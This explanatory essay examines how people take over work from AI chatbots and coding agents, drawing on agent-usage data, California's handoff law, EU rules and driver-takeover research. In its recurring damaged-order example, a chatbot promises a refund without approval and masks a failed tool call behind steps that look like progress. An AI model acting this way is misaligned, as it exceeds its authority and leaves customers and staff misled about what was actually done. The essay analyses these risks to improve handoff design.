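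Another possible explanation is that the slower employees were reading the earlier chat. Their replies would then have taken longer and fitted the problem better, so customers would have been happier without wondering who was typing. An experiment could separate these explanations by delaying some finished replies by a random number of seconds. If customers preferred the delayed replies even though the text was the same, the delay itself would be responsible.

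### Time to read and the wish for a quick reply

Receivers need time to read before they reply, but customers want a quick answer. In the Japanese experiments, receivers wrote poor replies when they had only three seconds to read, whichever summary they saw. However, Kagan and colleagues found that participants were especially keen to avoid delays after a chatbot had failed.

The field result eases this conflict somewhat. If instant replies make customers suspicious, an employee who spends 20 seconds reading the handoff summary may lose nothing, and may even seem more human. This holds whether customers are reassured by the delay itself or by better replies, because reading the summary is a good use of the delay and lets the employee write better replies.

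But the result doesn't show how long an employee can take to reply. Zhang and Narayandas's main measure of speed is the average reply time over a whole conversation, whereas employees have to do most of their reading before the first reply. Customers who have waited six minutes in a queue may have little patience left. The study also dates from 2021, and customers who now expect software to write fluently may suspect a bot however long the reply takes.

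The time an employee spends reading a transferred chat also keeps other customers waiting. At 30 seconds each, reading 100 chats takes 50 minutes. A shorter summary reduces this delay, and so does letting employees open the case while the customer is still in the queue. Opening it early doesn't make the customer wait longer if the employee would otherwise be idle or waiting for another customer to type.

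Zhang and Narayandas suggest that companies could deliberately delay the AI tool's suggestions, or tell customers that a person is replying and that AI only offers suggestions. The second idea seems better because an explanation is quicker and true, although customers might not believe it. A delay makes everyone wait in order to manage the customer's impression, and it doesn't help an employee who isn't using the time to read.

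For the damaged order, the employee could send a holding message such as "I'm reading your chat about the broken item and checking the refund. Give me a minute." This shows the customer that they won't have to start again, without promising a refund. It could backfire if the employee then asks for the order number. A chatbot could write the same message, so it doesn't prove that a person has arrived. The next reply can do more to show that if the employee has used the minute to read the chat.

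## Records from deployed services and the legal duty to provide a person

An employee can use that minute well only if the software has passed on the chat. Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom Fin and Salesforce Agentforce all pass on some form of the chat, according to the makers' documentation that Zhu and colleagues cited in November 2026.

| Product | What the person receives | For the damaged order |
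|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | The conversation history and relevant variables, which are values stored during the chat | The promise is in the history, but no variable holds it unless the shop created one |
| Fin | An AI-generated summary of the chat, if the company sets up a workflow to add it | The employee sees what Fin tried, and sees the promise only if the summary mentions it |
| Agentforce, for email | The whole exchange, in the same email thread | The employee has to scroll up and find the promise |

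The last column is an interpretation of the documentation, not a test result, and suggests that the products leave employees with different amounts of work. Variables, which resemble the key-value notes that the Japanese operators wrote, save reading when the shop knew in advance which values would matter. A summary saves more reading but can omit or invent things. The email thread saves none, though an employee answering email has more time. The customer has the same thread, so either of them can quote the line with the promise.

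In Microsoft's documentation, the employee reviews the context before continuing. That is sensible, but Zhu and colleagues found no check in any of the three that the employee had understood it. They also warn that a correct restatement doesn't prove full understanding, and that records of individual employees' competence can become intrusive. A light check might be enough for a shop. Before the reply box opens, the employee could answer a question about whether the refund is approved, only promised or already paid. If many employees chose the wrong answer, the summary would probably need rewriting.

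### How often agents stop and users step in

Product documentation doesn't show how often people have to catch up on an agent's work. Some of the best figures come from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, turn by turn. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

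New users, with around ten sessions of experience, interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks became harder. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of its stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
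|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

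Few of these events are handoffs in the strict sense, because the agent usually keeps the task. Users took over the work in only two of the listed categories, which make up 14% of interruptions. If that share holds for new and experienced users alike, users took over in about one turn in a hundred. But the user may also need to catch up before answering a question from the agent. Someone choosing between two approaches has to know what the agent has already tried, and a careless answer can send the agent in the wrong direction.

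Experienced users interrupted Claude more often, but they also let it act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Someone who approves every action has less reason to interrupt, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Claude served experienced users worse. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a move from approving steps to monitoring the work, although experienced users may also have set harder tasks.

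Claude classified the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic's researchers could not check the conversations by hand because of privacy rules. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moment. The records therefore show how many times Claude stopped, but not whether each stop was worth the interruption.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which gives a user little time to forget the goal. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September, and then became somewhat shorter. The user who comes back from a meeting to a finished worksheet generator is therefore unusual, though a product with so many users will still have many such cases.

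A short turn can still leave a lot to read. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Much of that text is probably code, and nobody needs to read all of it, but its length shows why users rely on summaries.

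People made about 70% of the planning decisions in these sessions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. So a returning user tends to know what the work is for but not how the agent did it.

These records are a poor guide to customer service. In Anthropic's February study, customer service made up no more than a few percent of actions on the company's public API, which other companies use to run their own agents. Only 0.8% of all actions on the API looked irreversible. The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and a service chatbot does something similar whenever it makes a promise.

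### Interventions on longer tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on its own research staff's use of coding agents between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported in September that these tasks "required" an intervention. That is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording, because a researcher may have stepped in when the agent would have managed alone.

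The figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those where people intervened and the work still failed. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear, and an AI classifier sorted the tasks. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of repair. Still, the figure shows that a successful result often depends on someone who can understand the work before it is finished.

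That person may be following several agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and a growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. Even someone who spent the whole workday watching agents, one at a time, would see less than a third of that work as it happened.

In Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. People may not have less to catch up on, though, because each intervention may come after a longer stretch of work.

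### How much work may precede a handoff

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that in May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

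The agent has about an even chance of failing at a task that would take an expert sixteen hours, or two working days, and a person who takes over could inherit a half-finished project.

The estimate is in human hours, and the agent may need far fewer, so it doesn't show how long an agent runs before a handoff. It also doesn't show how long the person would take to catch up. That may be quick even for a large task if a test soon reveals what is wrong, but it could take nearly as long as redoing the work if the person has to review every choice the agent made.

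Actual use also differs from the tests. Anthropic compared METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns, which lasted about 42 minutes. It cautioned that the two figures aren't directly comparable because METR's agents work without human help or real consequences, while users interrupt Claude and answer its questions.

On 20 November, METR replaced the May estimate with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate held for another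 year, models could finish tasks that take a person about ten working weeks.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such projections greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies, where tasks are messier and the horizons far shorter, and says that the gap between forecasts and practice is widening. Evidence of this kind is more relevant to handoffs than a benchmark is, because it comes from workplaces where a person has to deal with whatever the agent leaves behind, although neither company's staff are typical users.

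The November tests also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If agents finish the work that software can check and stop where judgement is needed, the receiver will get fewer routine tasks and more decisions that depend on understanding the whole case. In the shop, the chatbot would order the replacement correctly and pass on only the argument about the refund.

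### What customers report

Gartner (2026), a research company that sells advice to customer service managers, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Of those surveyed, 87% considered access to a person essential when companies use generative AI in customer service, and only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

The second figure matters because the savings that Kagan and colleagues simulated came from customers agreeing to try the chatbot first. A customer who struggles to get the damaged-order refund may go straight to an employee next time, even with a simple question. But people don't always do what they say they would, and a customer facing a long queue might give the chatbot another chance.

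Gartner also contrasts the 7% who used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact with the 49% who would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had provided one. It attributes the gap mainly to past disappointments. Part of the gap could also exist because some companies didn't offer a chatbot.

TechTarget Japan's *「また同じ説明か」 消費者の半数が離脱するAIチャットbotの“記憶喪失”* (2026), an article on chatbots' "memory loss", reports a survey on repetition by Twilio, which sells communication software to businesses. In April and May 2026, Twilio surveyed 7,652 consumers in 18 countries and regions, and 660 business leaders at companies with at least 500 employees. The Japanese part covered 351 consumers who had recently shopped online and 34 business leaders.

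In Japan, 83% of the leaders said their company's chatbot recognized returning customers and could refer to earlier exchanges. But 54% of the consumers said they had had to repeat information they had already given, and half had ended a conversation because the chatbot didn't have basic details such as their account.

The article presents this as a problem with handoffs to people, but the 54% figure refers to conversations with a chatbot, so it doesn't measure how many customers had to repeat themselves to an employee. Both groups could also be right, because the leaders described their own systems while consumers may have had any company's chatbot in mind. With only 34 leaders, the 83% represents about 28 people. And a company that sells tools for connecting customer data has an interest in finding that businesses need them.

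### When a contained chat is an abandoned one

The customers who broke off may look like successes in their company's reports. A conversation counts as contained if it ends without a transfer to a person, and a request counts as deflected if it never reaches the staff, whether or not the customer got help. Gartner warns against chatbots that become "containment traps" and recommends a visible path to a person, who also receives the information the chatbot has collected.

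Suppose the shop's chatbot handles 1,000 chats in a month. It solves the problem in 350. In 150 the customer gives up, and in another 100 the customer leaves and phones the next day. The other 400 go to an employee, and in 200 of those the customer asked for a person immediately. The shop could describe these results in at least four ways.

| What the shop counts as a success | Out of all 1,000 chats | Leaving out immediate requests for a person |
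|---|---|---|
| The chatbot solved the problem | 35% | 44% |
| The chat ended without a transfer | 60% | 75% |

A competitor that advertises 60% may therefore have a much better or much worse chatbot than one that advertises 75%. The percentage also depends on the kind of request, since a chatbot that mostly tells people where their parcel is will resolve more cases than one that handles damaged goods.

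To tell solved chats from abandoned ones, a company has to find out what happened next. Alibaba's seven-day check for returning customers is one way to do this, but it would miss a customer who gave up for good. A shop that keeps phone calls and chats in separate systems would also miss the 100 who phoned. Asking customers whether their problem was solved helps only if the dissatisfied ones answer.

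Anthropic had the same difficulty in its June study and defined a troubled coding session as abandoned if the attempt failed and produced no lines of code. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for other users. Customers who don't know how to rephrase a request, or that they can ask for a person, are in a similar position to novices. If they are also the most likely to give up on a service chatbot, a rising containment rate could hide poor service to the people who most need help.

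Payment terms can add to the problem. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. This is fair to the shop, which wouldn't pay for the chatbot's failure with the damaged order. It also gives a vendor a reason to prevent handoffs, either by building a better chatbot or by making it harder to reach a person. The incentive to make it harder is stronger if the contract counts conversations that customers abandon as ones the AI finished.

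### California's 15-minute rule

California has passed a law against chatbots that keep customers from reaching a person. The governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The full text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

The law covers businesses that provide goods and services to customers with a California account address and have more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the United States. It does not cover services with a free option, even if people can pay for an upgrade. Hospitals' communications about care and billing are exempt, as are consumer reporting agencies and some telecommunications and water services that comply with separate state rules. The shop in the damaged-order example would have to be a very large retailer for the law to apply.

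Such a business may not present its chatbot as a human, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. During regular business hours, the business must also give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. A menu option or a plain request in the chat is enough. The time limits depend on the situation.

| Situation | What the business must try to do |
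|---|---|
| A customer asks for a person | Connect them within 15 minutes, or give them a specific appointment within one business day |
| A customer asks a pharmacy that has a duty to consult under state rules | It may instead return the call within one business hour |
| A customer has already reached a person | Keep any further wait to 15 minutes, and all waits together to one hour |
| A customer writes by email or web form, or leaves a voicemail | No 15-minute limit applies |

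The business has to make a good-faith effort, which the law defines as using commercially reasonable and practicable standards meant to achieve compliance. A 20-minute wait on a busy day therefore isn't necessarily a violation. Outages, emergencies and unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's control can also excuse a delay.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. It's unclear from the text whether each customer who waits too long counts as a separate violation. If each does, 101 violations could cost about $1 million, which is a small sum for a company of this size but more than it would save by leaving a few chats unanswered.

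The 15-minute limit starts when a customer asks for a person. In the damaged-order case, the chatbot starts the transfer itself after the refund tool fails, and the customer may never have asked for one. A company could argue that no limit applies until the customer asks. Treating every escalation as a request would be safer for companies and better for customers, who shouldn't need to know which words trigger the limit.

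The law doesn't require the company to pass on the conversation. An employee who joins after 14 minutes meets the deadline even if they have no record of the chat and ask the customer to start again. The one-hour limit covers holds, waits and escalation queues, so time the customer spends repeating the story probably doesn't count towards it. The appointment option would give the employee time to read the case and check the refund before calling, but the law doesn't require that preparation either.

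Passing on the conversation doesn't appear in any of the official digests of successive drafts collected in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). The digests show that legislators raised the limit from five minutes to 15 and dropped a required complaints process. An earlier version described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have made businesses estimate the wait and let customers choose between text, email and phone, but the final law doesn't include those duties either. An estimate would have helped people decide whether to stay, as the average times did in the experiments by Kagan and colleagues.

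Opponents concentrated on the deadlines. In March, Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticized those in the five-minute version as too rigid and said that gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's goals. In June, a business coalition led by the state chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), still objected to "arbitrary time clocks". It also wanted companies to stay free to let AI assistants address a problem before escalation. The final law lets a chatbot answer first but forbids it to ignore a request for a person.

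The objection to short deadlines is partly right for handoffs. If managers are held responsible for late connections but not for employees who connect without knowing the case, they will tell employees to pick up quickly and read later. Fifteen minutes is enough time to read the case and still connect on time if the employee opens it while the customer waits. A future law could also require companies to pass the chat to the employee. An investigator could test this by giving the chatbot an order number and seeing whether the employee asks for it again. The rule would need an exception for identity checks, which a company may have good reason to repeat.

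### European rules on efficient contact and human intervention

The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83/EU) requires companies that sell at a distance to tell consumers, before a sale, how to contact them. The original wording asked for a telephone number "where available". In 2019, in a case that a German federation of consumer organizations had brought against Amazon (C-649/17), the Court of Justice held that this didn't always require a company to provide a telephone number, as long as consumers could contact it quickly and communicate with it efficiently. Online chat or a callback service could be enough.

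An amendment that has applied since May 2022 requires both a telephone number and an email address. It also extends the standard of quick contact and efficient communication to any other means of communication the company provides. The directive sets no limit in minutes and doesn't expressly require a person to answer, so its duty to make a person reachable is less definite than California's.

The directive doesn't mention passing on context either, but customers could base an argument on the word "efficiently". Someone who has explained the damaged order to a chatbot, an employee and then a supervisor could reasonably say that this isn't efficient communication. The Amazon judgment didn't decide that point. It concerned which channels a company must offer, and the chat in that case wasn't with a language model.

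Financial services have a more explicit rule. Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, covers contracts that consumers conclude at a distance, such as loans and insurance policies. If the company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, consumers have the right to request and obtain human intervention before they sign, and in justified cases afterwards. The person must use the same language as the pre-contract information.

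This right gives the consumer access to a person but, again, doesn't require that person to know what the chatbot said. A bank's chatbot might tell a customer that repaying a loan early is free when the contract includes a fee. The customer then asks for a person but doesn't bring up early repayment, believing that point is settled. An employee explains the loan accurately in general terms and doesn't mention the fee. The bank has provided the human intervention, but the customer may still sign because of the chatbot's mistake.

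## Comparison with drivers who take back control from automation

The employee at the bank was available but not ready, because they didn't know what the chatbot had said. Researchers have measured the gap between being available and being ready much more closely in drivers than in office workers. The driver of a partly automated car has to keep watching the road, but in a more highly automated one the driver may read or use a tablet until the car gives a takeover request. The car gives this request, often a sound with an icon, when it is about to reach a situation it can't handle.

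### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from the car's request that the driver take over, or from the hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

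The most useful results compare two conditions within the same study, because the car, the road and the instructions then stay the same.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s slower |
| A device in the driver's hands | 1.33 s slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| An earlier takeover in the same experiment | 1.00 s faster |
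| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| A request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster (five studies at most) |

In the first row, drivers with more time are slower to take over because they can wait, not because they are less able to take over. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average, though they could presumably have done it much sooner. Takeover time therefore reflects both what drivers are able to do and what they feel they need to do, and Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate the two.

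Studies of non-emergency takeovers are closer to most agent handoffs. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the car before it asked them to take over in a non-critical situation. They took significantly longer when they had been reading, and their times were substantially longer than in earlier publications. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review that puts the difference at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds when drivers aren't under time pressure.

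The same review warns against designing for the average driver, because a minority take far longer than the rest. The meta-analysis supports this, since conditions with slower averages also had a much wider spread between drivers (a correlation of 0.82). Similarly, if a shop allowed every employee only the average reading time, those who needed longer would have to start typing before they understood the case.

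Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where people know that a crash can't hurt them. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

### Short and long warnings

Drivers can take back control quickly and still do it badly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, had 32 BMW employees ride in a simulated automated car at 120 km/h while doing a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless it issued a takeover request. After about a quarter of an hour, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal an accident in their lane. The request came at that moment, five seconds before a collision for half of the drivers and seven seconds before for the other half. Another group drove the same route manually and got no warning.

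| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car: driver first braked after | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Automated car: driver first steered after | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Automated car: average acceleration | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Manual driving: average acceleration | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Acceleration here includes braking and swerving, so a high figure means a violent manoeuvre. Drivers with the longer warning used about half of the extra two seconds to decide what to do and left the other half for the manoeuvre. With the shorter warning, three drivers either stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

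Gold and colleagues conclude that a shorter warning produces faster but generally worse reactions. The evidence that the reactions are worse is thin, because the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups could easily be due to chance and the comparison includes only 28 drivers after exclusions. The contrast with manual driving is more convincing, even though only 13 manual drivers remained in the analysis. Drivers who took over with seven seconds' warning had slightly more time left for the manoeuvre than manual drivers who had five seconds in total, but they still braked or swerved about twice as hard. They had enough time to act but lacked the knowledge of the road that a manual driver already has.

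Most studies of agent handoffs have no group like those manual drivers. They compare one handoff summary with another, so they can show which summary is better but not how much the handoff itself worsens performance. For the damaged order, a shop could compare employees who had handled the whole chat with employees who took over after reading for 30 seconds or two minutes. If both groups wrongly paid the refund equally often, the errors would be due to the difficulty of the case rather than the handoff.

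### Why hands on the wheel do not show readiness

When drivers take back control, their steering settles much later than their first action. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off once the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more. The driver then drove for a minute before it came back on.

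In both drives, people made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds, then many, and their steering became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds. Nobody drove the whole route by hand for comparison, so the study shows when steering stopped changing, which may not be when it returned to normal. All the drivers had used this automation in two earlier studies, so people new to it might need longer.

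Merat and colleagues found that drivers performed better when the automation switched off at regular intervals, which they attribute to predictability. But in the other drive, the automation handed over control exactly when drivers were inattentive, so inattention could explain the difference just as well. The meta-analysis separately provides some support for predictability, based on a few studies in which drivers could anticipate the takeover request.

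Together, the experiments suggest that a driver can take half a minute to drive steadily after taking the wheel. A driver with their hands on the wheel is physically able to steer, but may not have seen the car behind or decided where to go. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, many drivers who changed lanes checked a side mirror, but only a minority looked over their shoulder. The lane was empty, but if a car had been in the blind spot, the same quick reaction could have caused a crash.

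Takeover time seems to depend little on what a driver is thinking about. In the meta-analysis, mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect on it once the researchers accounted for other factors, while holding a device had a large effect. Putting down a phone takes time, but a driver who was thinking hard about something else can still brake promptly.

In a customer chat, the time to the first reply has the same weakness, because an employee can send a quick greeting before understanding the problem, just as a driver can touch the wheel before regaining control. A better measure would resemble the count of steering corrections. For the first few minutes after a handoff, a shop could count replies that take back an earlier reply, questions the customer has already answered, and actions the chatbot had already completed. It would need to compare these counts with those from chats that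 one employee handled throughout, because people correct themselves in ordinary chats too.

Drivers in the experiment by Gold and colleagues often braked to gain time to think, but a sudden stop endangers the cars behind. An employee can gain time by sending a holding message, which carries little risk. This is one of the employee's clearest advantages over the driver.

### The older explanation from control rooms

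Psychologists described the problem long before anyone could test it in cars. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about people who supervise industrial plants. Designers automate whatever seems possible and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support. When the automation fails, something unusual is probably wrong with the plant. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be neither.

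Her account of awareness is the most relevant to handoffs. Operators who control a plant by hand keep conclusions in mind, such as what the temperature will do next and which valve they will soon need to open, rather than raw readings. These conclusions take time to form, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once, like the drivers who changed lanes without looking over their shoulder, can use only minimal information.

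A list of correct facts about the damaged order may therefore not prepare an employee to take over. The employee also needs the conclusions that someone handling the chat from the start would have reached. A handoff summary can state those conclusions only if its writer reached them.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could supervise well. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write a log doesn't help much, because they can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A chatbot that responds to a failed refund call with another attempt, then a different tool, then a promise, hides the failure in the same way, because each step looks like progress.

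An experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) supports the awareness part of this account. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, and then let it fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

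In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber studied which part of a task people should keep. Thirty people worked on a simulation that divided the work between person and machine in different ways, and the automation sometimes failed. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. When the machine chose between options instead, people had a lower workload and better awareness of the situation, but their performance improved only slightly.

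This result is awkward for AI agents, because people want them to carry out the actions. In risky cases, a shop could have the chatbot recommend a refund and an employee issue it. That might preserve the employee's awareness, but it would use much of the labour the chatbot was supposed to save. It makes more sense for a few expensive actions than for every order.

### The comparison, condition by condition

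The comparison with driving fits some conditions but not others. The table distinguishes between the employee who gets the damaged order from a queue and the user who glanced at a coding agent while doing something else.

| Condition | Driver | Employee who never saw the task | User who half-watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Often 5 to 10 seconds | Minutes, if the customer will wait | Usually as long as the user wants |
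| Events during the wait | The car keeps moving | The warehouse may ship; the customer may leave | The agent can stop, but other people may change the same files |
| Prior monitoring | Constant, occasional or none | None | Occasional |
| Readable record | No record, but the road is visible | The chat and the tool's log | The trajectory and the changed files |
| Reversibility | None after a crash | Can cancel an order before dispatch; can't unsay a promise | Can restore saved files; can't recall a sent email |
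| Physical control | Must find the wheel and pedals | Needs access and authority | Needs access to the files |
| Other work | Can put down the phone | Other customers are waiting | Must leave another task, perhaps with other agents running |

Some of the 35 to 40 seconds in the motorway study must come from getting used to the steering again, a physical adjustment that employees don't have to make. Neither that figure nor the 2.72-second average is an estimate of how long an employee needs. But as with drivers, there is a gap between an employee's first action and competent control.

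The readable record is a bigger difference, but it favours the employee less than it first appears to. A driver rarely needs to know what the car did ten minutes ago, because most of what matters is visible through the windscreen. The employee has no such view of the task and has to spend time reading the record to make up for it.

The time available also depends on other people, who can make the situation worse even though an agent that has stopped won't. In Yang and colleagues' example of a postponed meeting, a collaborator may ask for another date halfway through the agent's work. TaskVM flags the conflict for the user to settle instead of overwriting the collaborator's change. Without that flag, a user who paused the agent and later read the record carefully could still act on an outdated date.

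Other tasks may disrupt employees more than drivers when they take over, because an employee's other customers keep sending messages, whereas a driver who puts down a phone is done with it.

#### The employee who never saw the task

The comparison with driving fails in one basic respect for an employee who takes over a chat from a chatbot, because the employee was not present for the chat before the handoff. Even a driver who has read a newspaper for an hour was in the car, knows the destination, and has probably noticed the weather. Research on how long people can stay attentive doesn't apply either, since the employee never had to monitor the chat.

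Bainbridge's operators at the start of a shift are a better comparison than drivers for staff who take over a case from an AI. The operators knew they had missed the last few hours, so they spent time in the control room before taking responsibility. Staff can prepare in the same way by opening a case while the customer is still in the queue, which should take only a minute or two for a refund.

Employees also take over from chatbots throughout the day, whereas drivers may take over from automation only rarely. In the meta-analysis, drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Service employees should also improve with repetition, at least at using a familiar handoff screen. But each case is new, so they still have to find out what the chatbot promised that customer.

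#### The user who half-watched

The driving experiments are more relevant to a user who checks on an agent now and then. Like the supervisor who looks in between other chats, this user may believe that what they last saw is still accurate. The motorway study suggests that making the handoff predictable might help. A user could tell a coding agent to stop after each file, or at three o'clock, and be ready to look. Agents that stop only when they get stuck will tend to interrupt users who are thinking about something else.

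Merat and colleagues call regularly switching the automation off an impractical way to keep drivers involved. If an agent stopped after each file, the user could similarly lose most of the benefit of delegating the work. Planned stops are more useful just before an action the user can't reverse.

### The case that the problem recurs

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who use generative AI face the problems that pilots and plant operators faced decades ago. Its examples come mostly from programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot. It describes a shift from producing work to evaluating it, which leaves people less aware of what they are evaluating.

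In one study, programmers using Copilot couldn't use intuition to guess where a bug might be, because they had not written the code. Some ended up rewriting or abandoning it. Copilot users failed to finish their tasks more often than participants with ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. This is a clear example of the awareness problem, since they would presumably have been familiar with code they had written themselves.

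Like drivers who take back control, people who work with AI can miss errors. Some programmers skimmed the generated code or looked only for familiar keywords and structures. In a study of law exams, people with AI assistance were more likely to miss hidden issues. The chatbot's refund promise is a similar hidden issue, because a reader can follow every step of the case without noticing that the promise needs approval.

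Simkute and colleagues give another example that applies to people who supervise several agents. When traders on a digital stock exchange switched from making trades to monitoring them, they couldn't follow the trades in real time, so they began watching at a more general level. This took extra effort and made them miss more trades. A supervisor who reads one-line summaries of ten chats instead of the chats themselves is making the same compromise.

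The pilot operators who let conversations fail were also reluctant to intervene. However, this reluctance may depend on how confident people are. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Those operators knew they still had the skill to run it themselves. A new employee who doubts they could handle the refund has more reason to leave the chatbot in charge.

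*AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's article, uses Bainbridge's paper to examine office work in which an AI agent does the task and a person watches for mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar case about AI agents.

The evidence Simkute and colleagues collected is suggestive rather than direct. They set out to find parallels, so their review can't show how often the parallels fail. Their review also predates current agents. The programmers they describe were at the keyboard and could accept or reject each suggestion, which is different from returning to an hour of unsupervised work. If people lose awareness even at the keyboard, they should lose more when they leave, but today's agents may also make fewer mistakes that need catching.

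### The case that it differs

Bainbridge herself offers some of the best counterarguments, because she thought the danger varied between automated processes. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the automation can do it. Where the process can be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. Only failures that leave a few seconds to react require a reliable automatic response. If that response wasn't possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

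Driving at 120 km/h is close to the last kind, while most agent handoffs belong to the first two. The coding agent can stop with nothing lost. The damaged order can wait several minutes, as long as somebody tells the customer and the refund tool isn't still running. By this reasoning, a shop needs a chatbot that stops safely rather than employees who can take over in three seconds.

A pause gives people the time that the drivers in the five-second group didn't have, and a record gives them information to use in that time. A small evaluation described by Yang and colleagues suggests how much this can help. It tested Plover, a system that shows an agent's plan and lets users revise it. Plover's first author stepped in on 26 tasks that the agent had failed and improved the result in 23. Plover's developers rightly present this as an upper limit, since nobody knows the system better than the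 person who built it. Still, an expert with a readable plan could usually recover a failed task.

A pause only helps if the receiver uses it. Drivers with a longer warning used some of the extra time to make a better manoeuvre, because they could see the accident coming. An employee gets no such cue about a promise the chatbot made without approval, and a waiting customer gives them a reason to reply quickly. Even with no time limit, the employee can end up reading for only 20 seconds. In earlier experiments, people who missed errors in an agent's work usually had minutes to check it, so a lack of time can't have been their only problem.

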